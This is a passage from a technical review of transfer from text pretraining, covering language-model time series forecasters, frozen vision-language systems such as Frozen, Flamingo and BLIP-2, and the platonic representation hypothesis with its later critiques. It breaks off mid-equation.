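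Frozen random weights can be a strong baseline on algorithmic tasks. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), two-layer transformers with frozen random weights and only the embeddings and output layer trained solved four such tasks perfectly in all ten repetitions. Bektursun's random transformer did badly despite having six layers, so how well frozen random layers work depends heavily on the task and the setup.

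### Language models as forecasters

The largest practical test of this idea is time series forecasting, which means predicting the next values in a regular series of measurements, such as hourly electricity use. Text and time series are both sequences in which the past helps to predict the future, and in 2023 several groups reported that language models forecast well. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote the numbers as digits and let GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 continue the text. Their forecasts were about as good as those of purpose-built models, or better. Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models' bias towards simple, repeating patterns, which suits data with daily or yearly cycles.

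Others, like Lu and colleagues, attached trainable layers to a language model. *Time-LLM* (2023) kept the language model frozen, represented segments of a time series as mixtures of word embeddings, and added a description in English. It reported better results than specialised forecasting models. OneFitsAll used nearly the same method as Lu and colleagues, freezing GPT-2's attention and feedforward layers and training the position embeddings, layer norm, and input and output layers.

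Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested what the language model adds to these two systems and to a third, CALF, which also uses GPT-2. They made three altered versions of each system. One removed the language model and passed the input straight to the final layer. The other two replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer layer, trained from scratch. They compared the versions on 13 datasets using two measures of error, which gave 26 comparisons per system. One of the altered versions had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, in 22 for CALF and in 19 for OneFitsAll.

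This count favours the substitutes because the original has to beat all three. If the four versions were equally good, one of the substitutes would come out best in 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons. The OneFitsAll result is therefore what we would expect if GPT-2 made no difference, while the language model in Time-LLM seems to have made forecasts slightly worse. Time-LLM also took far longer to train, at 3,003 minutes on a weather dataset compared with about two for its substitutes.

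Tan and colleagues also gave CALF random weights in place of GPT-2's. When trained from scratch, this version had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons, and the original did in 3. With frozen weights, the text-trained version beat the random one in 14 of 16, though never by more than about 3%. Similarly, in the image experiments, text-trained weights had an advantage over frozen random weights that mostly disappeared with full training.

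They then shuffled the input values, which should increase a model's error more if it relies on the order of the data. On hourly readings from an electricity transformer, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and its substitutes' errors by 50–56%. They conclude that the language models contributed no special ability to use order. The exception is a small influenza dataset, where Time-LLM's error rose by 99% and its substitutes' errors by 73–77%.

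Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024) found that Time-LLM did as well or better with random weights, and suggests that the system failed to use the language model's knowledge. *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (2025) replaced the English prompts of such forecasters with random ones. In a test with two datasets and four forecast lengths, the error changed by less than 2% in seven of the eight cases and rose by 13% in the other. A model that used the meaning of its prompt should have done worse with a random one.

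### Replies with more data

Critics of these negative results argue that the tests were too small. In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a collection of over eight billion measurements, training on 55 datasets together and keeping seven others for testing only. In one version they kept GPT-2 frozen, and its text-trained weights gave a lower squared error than random weights on all 17 test datasets.

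The frozen random model is a weaker control than it looks, because it did worse than no language model at all on nearly every dataset. Frozen pretrained GPT-2 had lower squared error than the system without a language model on six of the ten datasets from familiar sources and six of the seven unfamiliar ones. The gains were largest on data whose statistical properties changed over time. On NASDAQ stock prices, an unfamiliar dataset, the squared error was 0.735 with GPT-2 and 1.854 without it.

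Qiu and colleagues also trained all of GPT-2's weights. The NASDAQ error was 0.749 when training started from text-trained weights, 0.793 when it started from random weights and 1.023 without GPT-2. Most of the improvement in this version therefore came from having a large trainable transformer, and text training added a little more.

They regard world knowledge as one of the main advantages of using language models for forecasting. Their best evidence is that leaving out the text prompts made forecasts worse, especially on unfamiliar data. But the prompts included statistics computed from the input series, which would help any model that can read numbers. Replacing GPT-2 with Qwen3, a much stronger language model, also didn't reliably improve the forecasts, which is hard to explain if the benefit came from world knowledge.

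The advantage of text-trained weights may also depend on how much data is available. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) found that when forecasting data was scarce, language models kept improving long after randomly initialised ones had stopped. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) used a large collection of 152 datasets and found mainly a difference in speed. They rounded each measurement to one of 1,024 levels and assigned the levels to tokens in the vocabulary of a small Qwen3 model. Full training from random weights needed 6.8 times as many steps to reach the same error as full training from text-trained weights, though the random model eventually became competitive.

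The explanation Roger and colleagues propose is that a model trained on text already has internal patterns that resemble time series, because text contains repetition, trends and sudden changes. To test this, they ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages through the frozen model and trained one linear map to turn its representations into curves, each as close as possible to some real series. The curves matched 686 different real series, compared with 54 when the model had random weights and 4 when random tokens replaced the passages.

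The match between text-derived curves and real series is suggestive but loose. The researchers used the first half of a real series to find the most similar text-derived curve, then took the rest of that curve as the forecast. The average error was 16% lower than from repeating the last value, a very crude forecast, but the method beat that forecast in only 37% of cases. They used one small model and one way of encoding numbers, and they acknowledge that the scale of the initial weights could explain part of the faster training, the same problem that affected bit memory.

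Some researchers have stopped adapting language models because of the dispute. *Chronicle* (2026) instead trains a single model on text and time series from the start. Bektursun's frozen Gemma layers did worse on continuous series than a classical network with random internal connections.

Across these experiments, pretraining on text usually brings a modest gain, which is largest when the body stays frozen, data is scarce or the sequence is long. This is evidence that general sequence processing transfers, such as matching tokens and following repeated patterns, but not that facts do. A model has no use for facts when it processes bit strings or unnamed image classes. A forecaster could in principle use one, for example that electricity demand falls on public holidays, but the results with random prompts and with a stronger language model give little sign of this. Roger and colleagues describe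 the transfer as "geometric rather than semantic", and their measurements support this in one case, where the Qwen3 model became worse at predicting text as full training on time series made it a better forecaster.

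## Images as prompts for a language model with frozen weights

Lu and colleagues tested a frozen GPT-2 on images, but it could only sort them into unnamed classes. In 2021, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues built a system called Frozen, which takes a picture as a prompt and answers in words, so word meanings and stored facts can contribute to its answers. Later systems score much higher, but Frozen's control experiments still help to separate what came from text training from what came from the pictures.

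### From a picture to two embeddings

Frozen's language model has seven billion parameters in 32 layers and was trained on C4, a public collection of web text. The image encoder is a convolutional network that starts from random weights. It scans a picture for local patterns and condenses it into one list of numbers. A linear map turns that list into two embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, the same length as the language model's word embeddings. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also tried one and four embeddings per picture, but two worked best.

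They trained the encoder on Conceptual Captions, a public set of about three million pictures with captions. For a picture $x$ with caption $y_1, \dots, y_L$, training adjusts the encoder to maximise

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_l \mid i_1, i_2, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

Here $i_1$ and $i_2$ are the embeddings that the encoder computes from the picture, and $\theta$ is the frozen weights of the language model. Apart from the two image embeddings, this is ordinary next-token training. If the caption is "a dog on a beach", thousands of words could follow the first "a", and training changes the encoder so that its two embeddings make "dog" more probable there and "beach" more probable after the second "a".

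The language model's weights never change, so the encoder must learn to produce inputs that the model already responds to usefully. One pass through the captions, about 12 hours of computing, was usually enough to train the encoder.

Every training example had one picture followed by one caption. The trained system can still accept several pictures anywhere in a prompt, partly because the language model uses the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions. A user can therefore put a few pictures with questions and answers before a new picture and question.

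### A prompt made of numbers

The method extends prefix tuning, which Li and Liang (2021) developed for text tasks in *Prefix-Tuning*. They observed that context can steer a language model without changing its weights. Putting "Barack" in the context, for example, makes "Obama" much more likely to come next. In principle, some context should also make a model turn a data table into a sentence, but the right words are hard to find.

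Li and Liang therefore learned the context directly as numbers. Their prefix works like a few extra tokens that correspond to no real word, and it supplies values for every layer of the model. With a prefix about 0.1% the size of the model, GPT-2 described tables about as well as it did after full fine-tuning. A different model summarised news articles slightly worse with a prefix than with fine-tuning.

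Prefix tuning uses the same prefix for every input of a task, while Frozen computes a new one for each picture. Frozen also sets only the input embeddings, which makes it closer to prompt tuning, a simpler variant of prefix tuning that changes only the input. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) describe Frozen's prefix as an "image-conditional prompt". They use "visual prompt" to mean a single learned pattern of pixels that they add to every picture so that a frozen image model performs a new task.

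Frozen's blind baseline works like prefix tuning. If every picture is black, the encoder always produces the same two embeddings, so training it amounts to learning one fixed prompt. The blind score therefore measures how well the language model performs with a good fixed prompt and no visual information.

### How much the picture adds

The main test, VQAv2, consists of short questions about photographs, and its makers designed it to make guessing harder. In the first version, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. For the second version, described in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) asked people to find, for each question, a similar photograph with a different answer. A system that can't see the photographs has to answer both the same way,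 so it should get at least one wrong.

Guessing still works for some questions in the balanced version. For 22% of the questions, people found no suitable second photograph, such as one of a banana that wasn't yellow. Always answering "yes" scores 24%, and a model that Goyal and colleagues trained on only the questions and answers scored 43%.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tested four versions of their system on VQAv2. Each example in the prompt was a picture with a question and its answer, and no weights changed during the test.

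| Version | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| Blacked-out pictures | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| Language model also fine-tuned on captions | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Whole system trained from scratch on captions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of Frozen's score doesn't depend on the picture. The blind version reaches 89% of Frozen's accuracy without examples and 87% with four. The pictures add between two and five percentage points. The test has about 214,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain a gap of that size, though another training run might have given somewhat different scores.

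Most of the gain from examples also occurs without the images. Four examples raise Frozen's score by 8.7 points and the blind version's by 7.1. The blind version can't learn anything about pictures from the examples, so it probably learns what the answers look like, for instance that they tend to be one or two words long.

The blind score is itself evidence that something carried over from text. The version trained from scratch learned English only from captions, with no questions in its training data, so its score of zero is unsurprising. The text-trained model can answer questions and has learned which answers are common, which accounts for the rise from 0 to 26.2%. The further rise to 29.5% required the system to connect images with language.

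Captions may also be a poor way to teach an encoder which details to pass on. A model can write the caption "a man on a beach" without knowing the color of the man's towel, but it might need the color to answer a question. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues added VQAv2 questions to the training data, accuracy rose to 48.4%, compared with 39.1% for a blind version trained the same way. The images therefore added 9.3 points, nearly three times as much as before. A specialised system of the time scored 73.8%.

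Fine-tuning the language model on captions made it worse, and without examples it did no better than a system that always answers "yes". Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of caption data compared with the text the model had been trained on.

### Facts that came from text

The captions allow a strict test of stored facts because Conceptual Captions replaces proper names with general words, such as "person" for a named actor. If Frozen names someone when given a picture, the name must come from text pretraining or from the prompt.

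In the best-known example, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues showed Frozen a picture of an airplane and asked who invented it. Without examples in the prompt, Frozen answered vaguely that the inventor was "an aerospace engineer". They think it had learned from the captions to avoid names. Since the language model was frozen, this habit must have come through the two embeddings, which evidently encoded the style of a caption as well as the content of the picture. When the researchers put two examples before the question, a microscope with the name Zacharias Janssen and a Model T with the name Henry Ford, Frozen answered that the Wright brothers had invented the airplane.

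To produce this answer, the encoder has to output something that the language model treats like the word "airplane", and the language model then has to retrieve a fact it learned from articles in C4. However, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues sometimes needed three or four attempts to get a good answer, and they give no success rate. They also don't report a blind version of this example, and the Wright brothers would be a reasonable guess after a microscope and a Model T even without the images. The example also only requires recognizing a general category, and models are worse at recalling facts about a particular person or building from a picture than from its name.

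OKVQA is a broader test, with questions about pictures that require outside knowledge. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues never trained on it. They compared the seven-billion-parameter model with a 400-million-parameter model trained on the same text.

| Version | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, 7 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.7 | 12.6 |
| Frozen, 400 million parameters | 4.0 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
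| Language model also fine-tuned on captions | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Blacked-out pictures | 3.3 | 7.2 | 0.0 |

The larger model scores almost twice as high with four examples, which Tsimpoukelli and colleagues take as a sign that its greater store of facts helps with pictures. But a larger model is also better at understanding questions and learning from examples, so the gap alone doesn't show that facts made the difference. The blind results add little evidence. Frozen leads the blind model by about 2.5 points with no example or one, and the blind model's drop to zero with four examples looks more like a failed run than a measure of how well it can guess.

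*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows a cleaner comparison because it connected frozen image encoders to several frozen language models. With the same image encoder, increasing the language model from 2.7 billion to 6.7 billion parameters within one family raised the VQAv2 score by 0.8 points, from 53.5 to 54.3, and the OKVQA score by 4.7 points, from 31.7 to 36.4. In a second family of language models, the gains were 2.1 and 5.2 points, respectively. Better understanding of the questions alone should have improved both scores by similar amounts, so the extra gain on OKVQA suggests that the models use knowledge from text to answer. However, the test can't separate facts about particular things from general knowledge about the world.

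### New names for familiar things

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also tested whether Frozen could learn a word from the prompt. They showed it pictures of two kinds of thing, such as cats and dogs, with the sentences "this is a dax" and "this is a blicket". Then they gave it a new picture of one kind and "this is a" to complete. The words are made up, so their meanings can't be stored in the weights, although the encoder may have learned to recognize the animals from captions.

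With one picture of each kind and a sentence explaining the task, Frozen gave the right word 53.4% of the time. Picking one of the two words at random would score 50%. With five pictures of each kind, Frozen reached 58.9%, compared with 45.3% for a version without access to the pictures. With the real names of the things, accuracy was about 66%. A method trained specifically for such tasks reached 84.2%.

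Tsimpoukelli and colleagues report that varied pictures help very slightly more than repetition. Frozen scored 58.5% with one picture of each kind, repeated five times. With five new words instead of two, it scored between 20% and 22%, about the same as guessing.

In a harder version, the model had to use the new word to answer a question about another picture that showed both things. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the single correct one. Frozen's accuracy rose from 1.6% with no pictures of the new things to 7.9% with five of each, while the blind version never got above 1.3%. These scores are very low, but unlike on VQAv2, nearly all of the accuracy comes from the picture.

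Part of this ability resembles the match-and-copy rule of an induction head, which here would match two pictures of cats and copy the word "dax". Text training often requires this kind of linking, for example when an article introduces an unfamiliar name and then uses it. The experiment doesn't show which attention heads are involved, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### From frozen to jointly trained models

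A year later, *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) kept a much larger language model frozen, with 70 billion parameters in the biggest version. Its image encoder, already trained on pairs of pictures and text, was also frozen. The researchers inserted new layers between those of the language model to let each text token draw on 64 embeddings from the latest picture. A gate multiplied the output of each new layer by a number that started at zero, so the model at first behaved exactly as the original language model did on text, and the pictures gained influence gradually during training.

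Flamingo scored 56.3% on VQAv2 and 50.6% on OKVQA when given two examples in text form without their pictures. With four example pictures it scored 63.1% and 57.4%, and with 32 it scored 67.6% and 57.8%. Its training data included 43 million web pages with pictures in their original places among the text. Leaving these pages out when training a smaller version of Flamingo lowered the average score across five tests by 17 points.

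To test what freezing preserves, Alayrac and colleagues used the same small version to compare a frozen language model with one that they fine-tuned together with the new layers and one that they trained from random weights.

| Language model | OKVQA | VQAv2 | Video captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 42.1 | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 33.7 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| From random weights | 31.5 | 45.6 | 50.1 |

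Fine-tuning did not hurt the captions of short videos, but it lowered scores on both question-answering tests by more than eight points. On those tests, the fine-tuned model scored only about two points higher than the one that had never trained on text. Alayrac and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. In Frozen, fine-tuning on captions also hurt question answering.

In BLIP-2, Li and colleagues placed a small transformer between the image encoder and the language model to reduce each picture to 32 embeddings. They first trained it to match pictures with their captions without involving the language model, then trained it by passing the error signal back through the frozen language model, as in Frozen. Without the first step, accuracy fell sharply. The best version scored 65.0% on VQAv2 with 108 million parameters trained in the second stage, while Flamingo scored 56.3% with 10.2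 billion trained. Flamingo was still ahead on OKVQA, with 50.6% against 45.9%. Li and colleagues suspect this is because its language model was larger and contained more knowledge.

BLIP-2 didn't improve when the prompt contained examples. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which had only one picture per sequence, so the model never learned how several pictures relate. Frozen had the same kind of data and did improve on VQAv2, but the blind version matched most of those gains. A model seems to need training on sequences with several pictures before it can learn from examples that include pictures.

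*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained LLaVA in two stages and froze the language model only in the first. That stage trained a linear map between a frozen image encoder and the language model, using 595,000 captioned pictures. The second stage fine-tuned the language model as well, on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning problems that GPT-4 had written from captions and lists of object locations, without seeing the pictures. This made LLaVA much better at conversation, but because the language model's weights had changed, it is harder to tell what the model contributed from its training on text alone.

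Many developers now train on pictures and text from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) turns each patch of a picture into an embedding, mixes these embeddings with text tokens in one transformer, and trains the transformer to predict only the text. This objective is close to Frozen's, but every weight is trainable. According to *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026), Chameleon converts pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and Fuyu-8B feeds patches of pixels into the transformer without a separate image encoder. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Gemini, Llama 4 and K2.5 among the models that include vision from the beginning.

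Many models in use in 2026 keep Frozen's basic layout. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* that popular models with downloadable weights, such as Mistral Large 4 and Inkling 2 Small, still use a separately trained image encoder. As in Frozen, the encoder's output enters the transformer as a series of embeddings, but the transformer is also trained on images. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls this arrangement mid-fusion.

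Liew and colleagues also trained models of up to 3.5 billion parameters on text and then on picture data, and estimated how many tokens of picture data each text token could replace. A thousand text tokens replaced about 13 tokens when the models predicted short captions, and about 1,340 when they predicted web pages that mix text and pictures. Captions are short and unlike ordinary prose, which may be why pretraining on prose hardly helps to predict them.

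This doesn't contradict the results from Frozen and Flamingo, which come from question-answering tests. Liew and colleagues found that better caption prediction didn't reliably raise scores on questions about pictures. They also fixed the total amount of text and captions and varied only the order. When a one-billion-parameter model trained on all the text first and then on captions alone, it chose the sensible ending of a short passage 31.4% of the time, compared with 48.6% when the two were mixed throughout. Mixing in text from the start guards against the forgetting that earlier systems avoided by freezing the language model's weights.

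### Current models without the picture

Blind baselines remain necessary for today's models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from six tests of visual understanding without the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. This figure isn't corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so it overstates how much the models know without the visual input.

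The models usually didn't mention that the pictures were missing, and described details of them anyway. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no picture and asked it to guess, it did markedly worse. A blind test can therefore underestimate how much of a score comes from text if the model is told that the picture is missing. In a more extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the questions of a chest X-ray test. Although it had never received an X-ray, it outperformed the leading models and was, on average, more than ten points more accurate than radiologists.

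How well these models do without the picture depends heavily on the test. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found that seven open models fell to near chance without it on three tests, one of which asks whether a given object is in the photograph. But two of the models lost only about 3% of their accuracy when three quarters of the image tokens were removed.

Lan and colleagues then blacked out only the object. One of the largest models, Qwen3-VL-32B, still answered that the object was there in 90% of cases, compared with 96% for the intact photographs. Some of these answers may come from the object's outline. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, the models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. For example, a baseball field makes a glove likely even when none is visible. A fully blind baseline would miss this kind of guessing,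 because the model uses the rest of the picture and which objects usually appear together.

Choosing questions carefully can remove most of the advantage of guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has 522 tasks, such as judging whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. A model that was not shown the pictures passed only four of them on all three attempts. It passed 67 at least once, mostly questions with two possible answers, which is about the rate expected by chance.

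## A linear map between image and text representations

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained Frozen's image encoder through the language model, so the encoder could adapt to the inputs the language model responded to. Their results therefore don't show whether separately trained image and language models represent a concept such as a dog in compatible ways. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested this by freezing both models and training only a linear map between them.

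### Why a linear map is a stricter test

A linear map multiplies every representation by the same table of numbers. If $h$ is the list of numbers that the image encoder computes for part of a picture, the language model receives the embedding $e = Wh$, and training can change only the table $W$. The map can rotate, stretch or discard parts of $h$, but it does the same to every picture, so it can't apply one rule to dogs and another to buses. It also preserves mixtures:

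$$W\left(\tfrac{1}{2}h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}Wh_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}Wh_2$$

If the encoder represents a husky halfway between a wolf and a cat, a linear map will place the husky's embedding halfway between theirs too. The image representation must therefore already contain the differences that matter for the caption, in a layout that suits the language model. A trainable image network can instead learn from the captions to separate huskies from wolves, even if nothing in its earlier training did.

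The test is still fairly easy to pass. For one of the encoders, $W$ contains about 4.2 million numbers, enough to amplify a faint difference that the encoder itself hardly uses. The language model's frozen layers also process the embeddings further. A good caption therefore shows that the language model can use the image representation after one fixed linear transformation, but the two models could still organize their representations quite differently.

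### Three image encoders

The language model was GPT-J, a text-only model with six billion parameters. Merullo and colleagues trained the maps on Conceptual Captions, the collection used for Frozen, and compared three image encoders whose training involved different amounts of language. BEiT learned to predict hidden parts of pictures, without labels. NF-ResNet-50 learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes from WordNet, a taxonomy of English words. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. The control was an NF-ResNet-50 with random weights.

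In the table, the caption score measures how closely the captions match those people wrote for the same photographs, with more credit for informative words. The VQAv2 columns give accuracy on the question-answering test used for Frozen, with zero or four examples in the prompt. The last column shows how often the caption named the right animal, out of 50 kinds.

| Image encoder | Caption score | VQAv2, no examples | VQAv2, 4 examples | Right animal (%) |
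|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (captions) | 54.9 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 59 |
| NF-ResNet-50 (class labels) | 36.2 | 27.6 | 39.2 | 43 |
| BEiT (pictures only) | 22.3 | 24.9 | 31.7 | 13 |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | 4.8 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| No image input | not tested | 20.6 | 37.0 | not tested |

Captions were better when the encoder's training included more language, but even BEiT did far better than the random encoder. Training the image encoder along with the map did not help. NF-ResNet-50 scored 35.3 on captions this way, slightly lower than with frozen weights.

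The pictures contributed much less to answering questions. With no examples, the random encoder beats the model with no image input by almost five points, probably because training can still find a good fixed prompt, as with Frozen's blind baseline. The random encoder is therefore the fairer control. CLIP beats it by 8.0 points without examples and by 2.9 with four. BEiT does no better than the random encoder without examples and does worse with four.

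To find out what did carry over from BEiT, Merullo and colleagues examined the animals that captions misidentified. With BEiT, a caption might call a squirrel a rabbit, for example, but both are small and furry. The 37,000 photographs came with a list of 85 properties, such as stripes, claws or living in the jungle. The researchers compared each animal with the one that the captions most often confused it with. The two shared 62% of their properties on average for BEiT, 68% for NF-ResNet-50 and 59% for CLIP. They conclude that all three encoders transfer visual properties about equally well, while encoders trained with language transfer categories better.

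These similar percentages are weaker evidence that properties transfer equally well than they appear. CLIP's mistakes come from the 41% of photographs that were hardest for it, and BEiT's come from 87% of the photographs. Two animals picked at random would also share some properties.

The evidence on categories is stronger. Simple classifiers that the researchers trained directly on BEiT's representations also did worse on fine distinctions, so the map did not cause the loss of information. Further training of the same network on labelled pictures raised BEiT's caption score from 22.3 to 51.0, almost level with CLIP. The number of embeddings per picture ranged from two for NF-ResNet-50 to 196 for BEiT, and BEiT did worst despite having the most.

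How researchers train the map also matters. In *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction*, Park, Lee and Sohn (2024) kept the linear map but added a second training goal. They scored how strongly each picture and its caption separately match every word in the language model's vocabulary, and trained the map to make the two sets of scores agree. With CLIP and GPT-J, the same models as before, the caption score rose from 54.9 to 75.3. With BEiT and a smaller language model, accuracy on VQAv2 with four examples was 45.7%, compared with 31.7% for Merullo and colleagues. The difference in language models may explain part of that gain. Still, BEiT's original result probably understates how much a model trained only on pictures has in common with a language model.

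### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer a general explanation for such results. They propose that neural networks trained on different data, for different goals and even on different modalities are converging on similar representations because all their data come from the same world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only from the shadows they cast on a wall; images and text would likewise be shadows of the world. Huh and colleagues expect more convergence in larger models and in models trained on more tasks, since fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

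They support this with a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Some models learn to tell whether two observations, $x_a$ and $x_b$, occurred close together in time. In the ideal case, the similarity of their representations $f$ becomes

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, two pictures occur together as often as the matching sentences do. The image model and the language model then end up with the same similarities. Colors are a real example. Huh and colleagues built one layout of colors from how often they occur together in photographs and took others from language models. Both roughly match the layout that people perceive.

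To compare real models, they used shared nearest neighbours. An image model processes $n$ pictures and a language model processes the $n$ captions. For each item $i$, the researchers find the $k$ pictures most similar to its picture and the $k$ captions most similar to its caption, and count how many items are on both lists:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

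An invented example with six items and $k = 2$ shows how this works.

| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | wolf, cat | sledge, wolf | 0.5 |
| Wolf | husky, snowy forest | husky, snowy forest | 1 |
| Cat | husky, wolf | sofa, husky | 0.5 |
| Sofa | cat, sledge | cat, husky | 0.5 |
| Sledge | snowy forest, sofa | husky, snowy forest | 0.5 |
| Snowy forest | wolf, sledge | sledge, wolf | 1 |

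The score is 0.67, the average of the last column. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1) = 2/5 = 0.40$ on average, so chance would account for much of the 0.67.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia and $k = 10$, which puts chance at about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text matched image models more closely. The highest score was 0.16, so on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same. This is far above chance but far below the maximum of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also point out that some information exists in only one modality, since a sentence can't convey what a total solar eclipse looks like and a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech. When they compared captions of different lengths for the same pictures, the more detailed ones matched the pictures better.

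### Corrections for model size

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that larger models can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what they represent. The problem mainly affects measures of overall structure, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other.

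Suppose two unrelated models describe each of $n$ items with $d_x$ and $d_y$ independent random numbers, all with a variance of 1. The squared covariances between all the numbers of one model and all those of the other then add up to

$$\frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1}$$

on average, not to zero. Wide models therefore match by accident when there are few items, and in the original setup the number of values per item was up to eight times the number of items. Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 32 layers offer 1,024.

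Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair the pictures with the wrong captions many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. From this they take a threshold $\tau$ that, for example, only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

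Before the correction, CKA between image and language models rose with the language model's ability (correlation 0.86). Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, which is weak evidence for some convergence in overall structure. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close to each other, but not in how far apart things are. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the platonic one.

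Random weights can also produce high similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models, so a high score can come from the architecture. The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics problems. If models converged because they represented the world more accurately, they should be most alike on the problems they get right.

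### Many more pictures

Gröger and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that this collection is too small for the surviving result to mean much. An item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, and some have little to do with the item. Two models may agree on them only because the collection contains nothing closer.

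They therefore searched for neighbours in larger collections. With 1,024 items, an image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%. That is still far above chance, which is below one in a million at this size, but models with the same representation should share their neighbours at every scale. Pairs of models for the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. With more items, each model's nearest neighbours are closer matches by its own measure of similarity. For a photograph of a car, the image model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car.

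Agreement held up when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of the collection, whatever the collection's size. The two kinds of model thus share broad categories but not finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data should produce such a broad match.

They tested whether short captions caused the gap by having a model write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs in 1,000 classes. More detail increased agreement between image and language models on how far apart the photographs are, but only up to about 100–250 words. Beyond that, agreement stayed at 51–58% of the agreement between two image models. Missing information in captions therefore explains only part of the gap. Scores also fell when one picture had many captions or one caption had many pictures, although the models had not changed, so this result is evidence mainly about the measure.

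The trend for better language models to agree more closely with image models also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, agreement levelled off among the recent ones. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. The existing image models used for comparison may have limited the agreement.

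Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute these disagreements to differences in how strict the measures are. They order the criteria for agreement so that meeting a strict one implies meeting the looser ones below it. The platonic hypothesis is that representations agree by the strictest criterion, but the evidence for it is shared neighbours, one of the loosest.

### Word directions moved between models

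Similarity scores measure how models arrange their representations, but not how the models use that arrangement. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested the latter by taking the direction for a word from one model and adding it to another model's internal state.

For each word $t$, they computed the direction in a middle layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

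$$v_t = J^{\top} u_t$$

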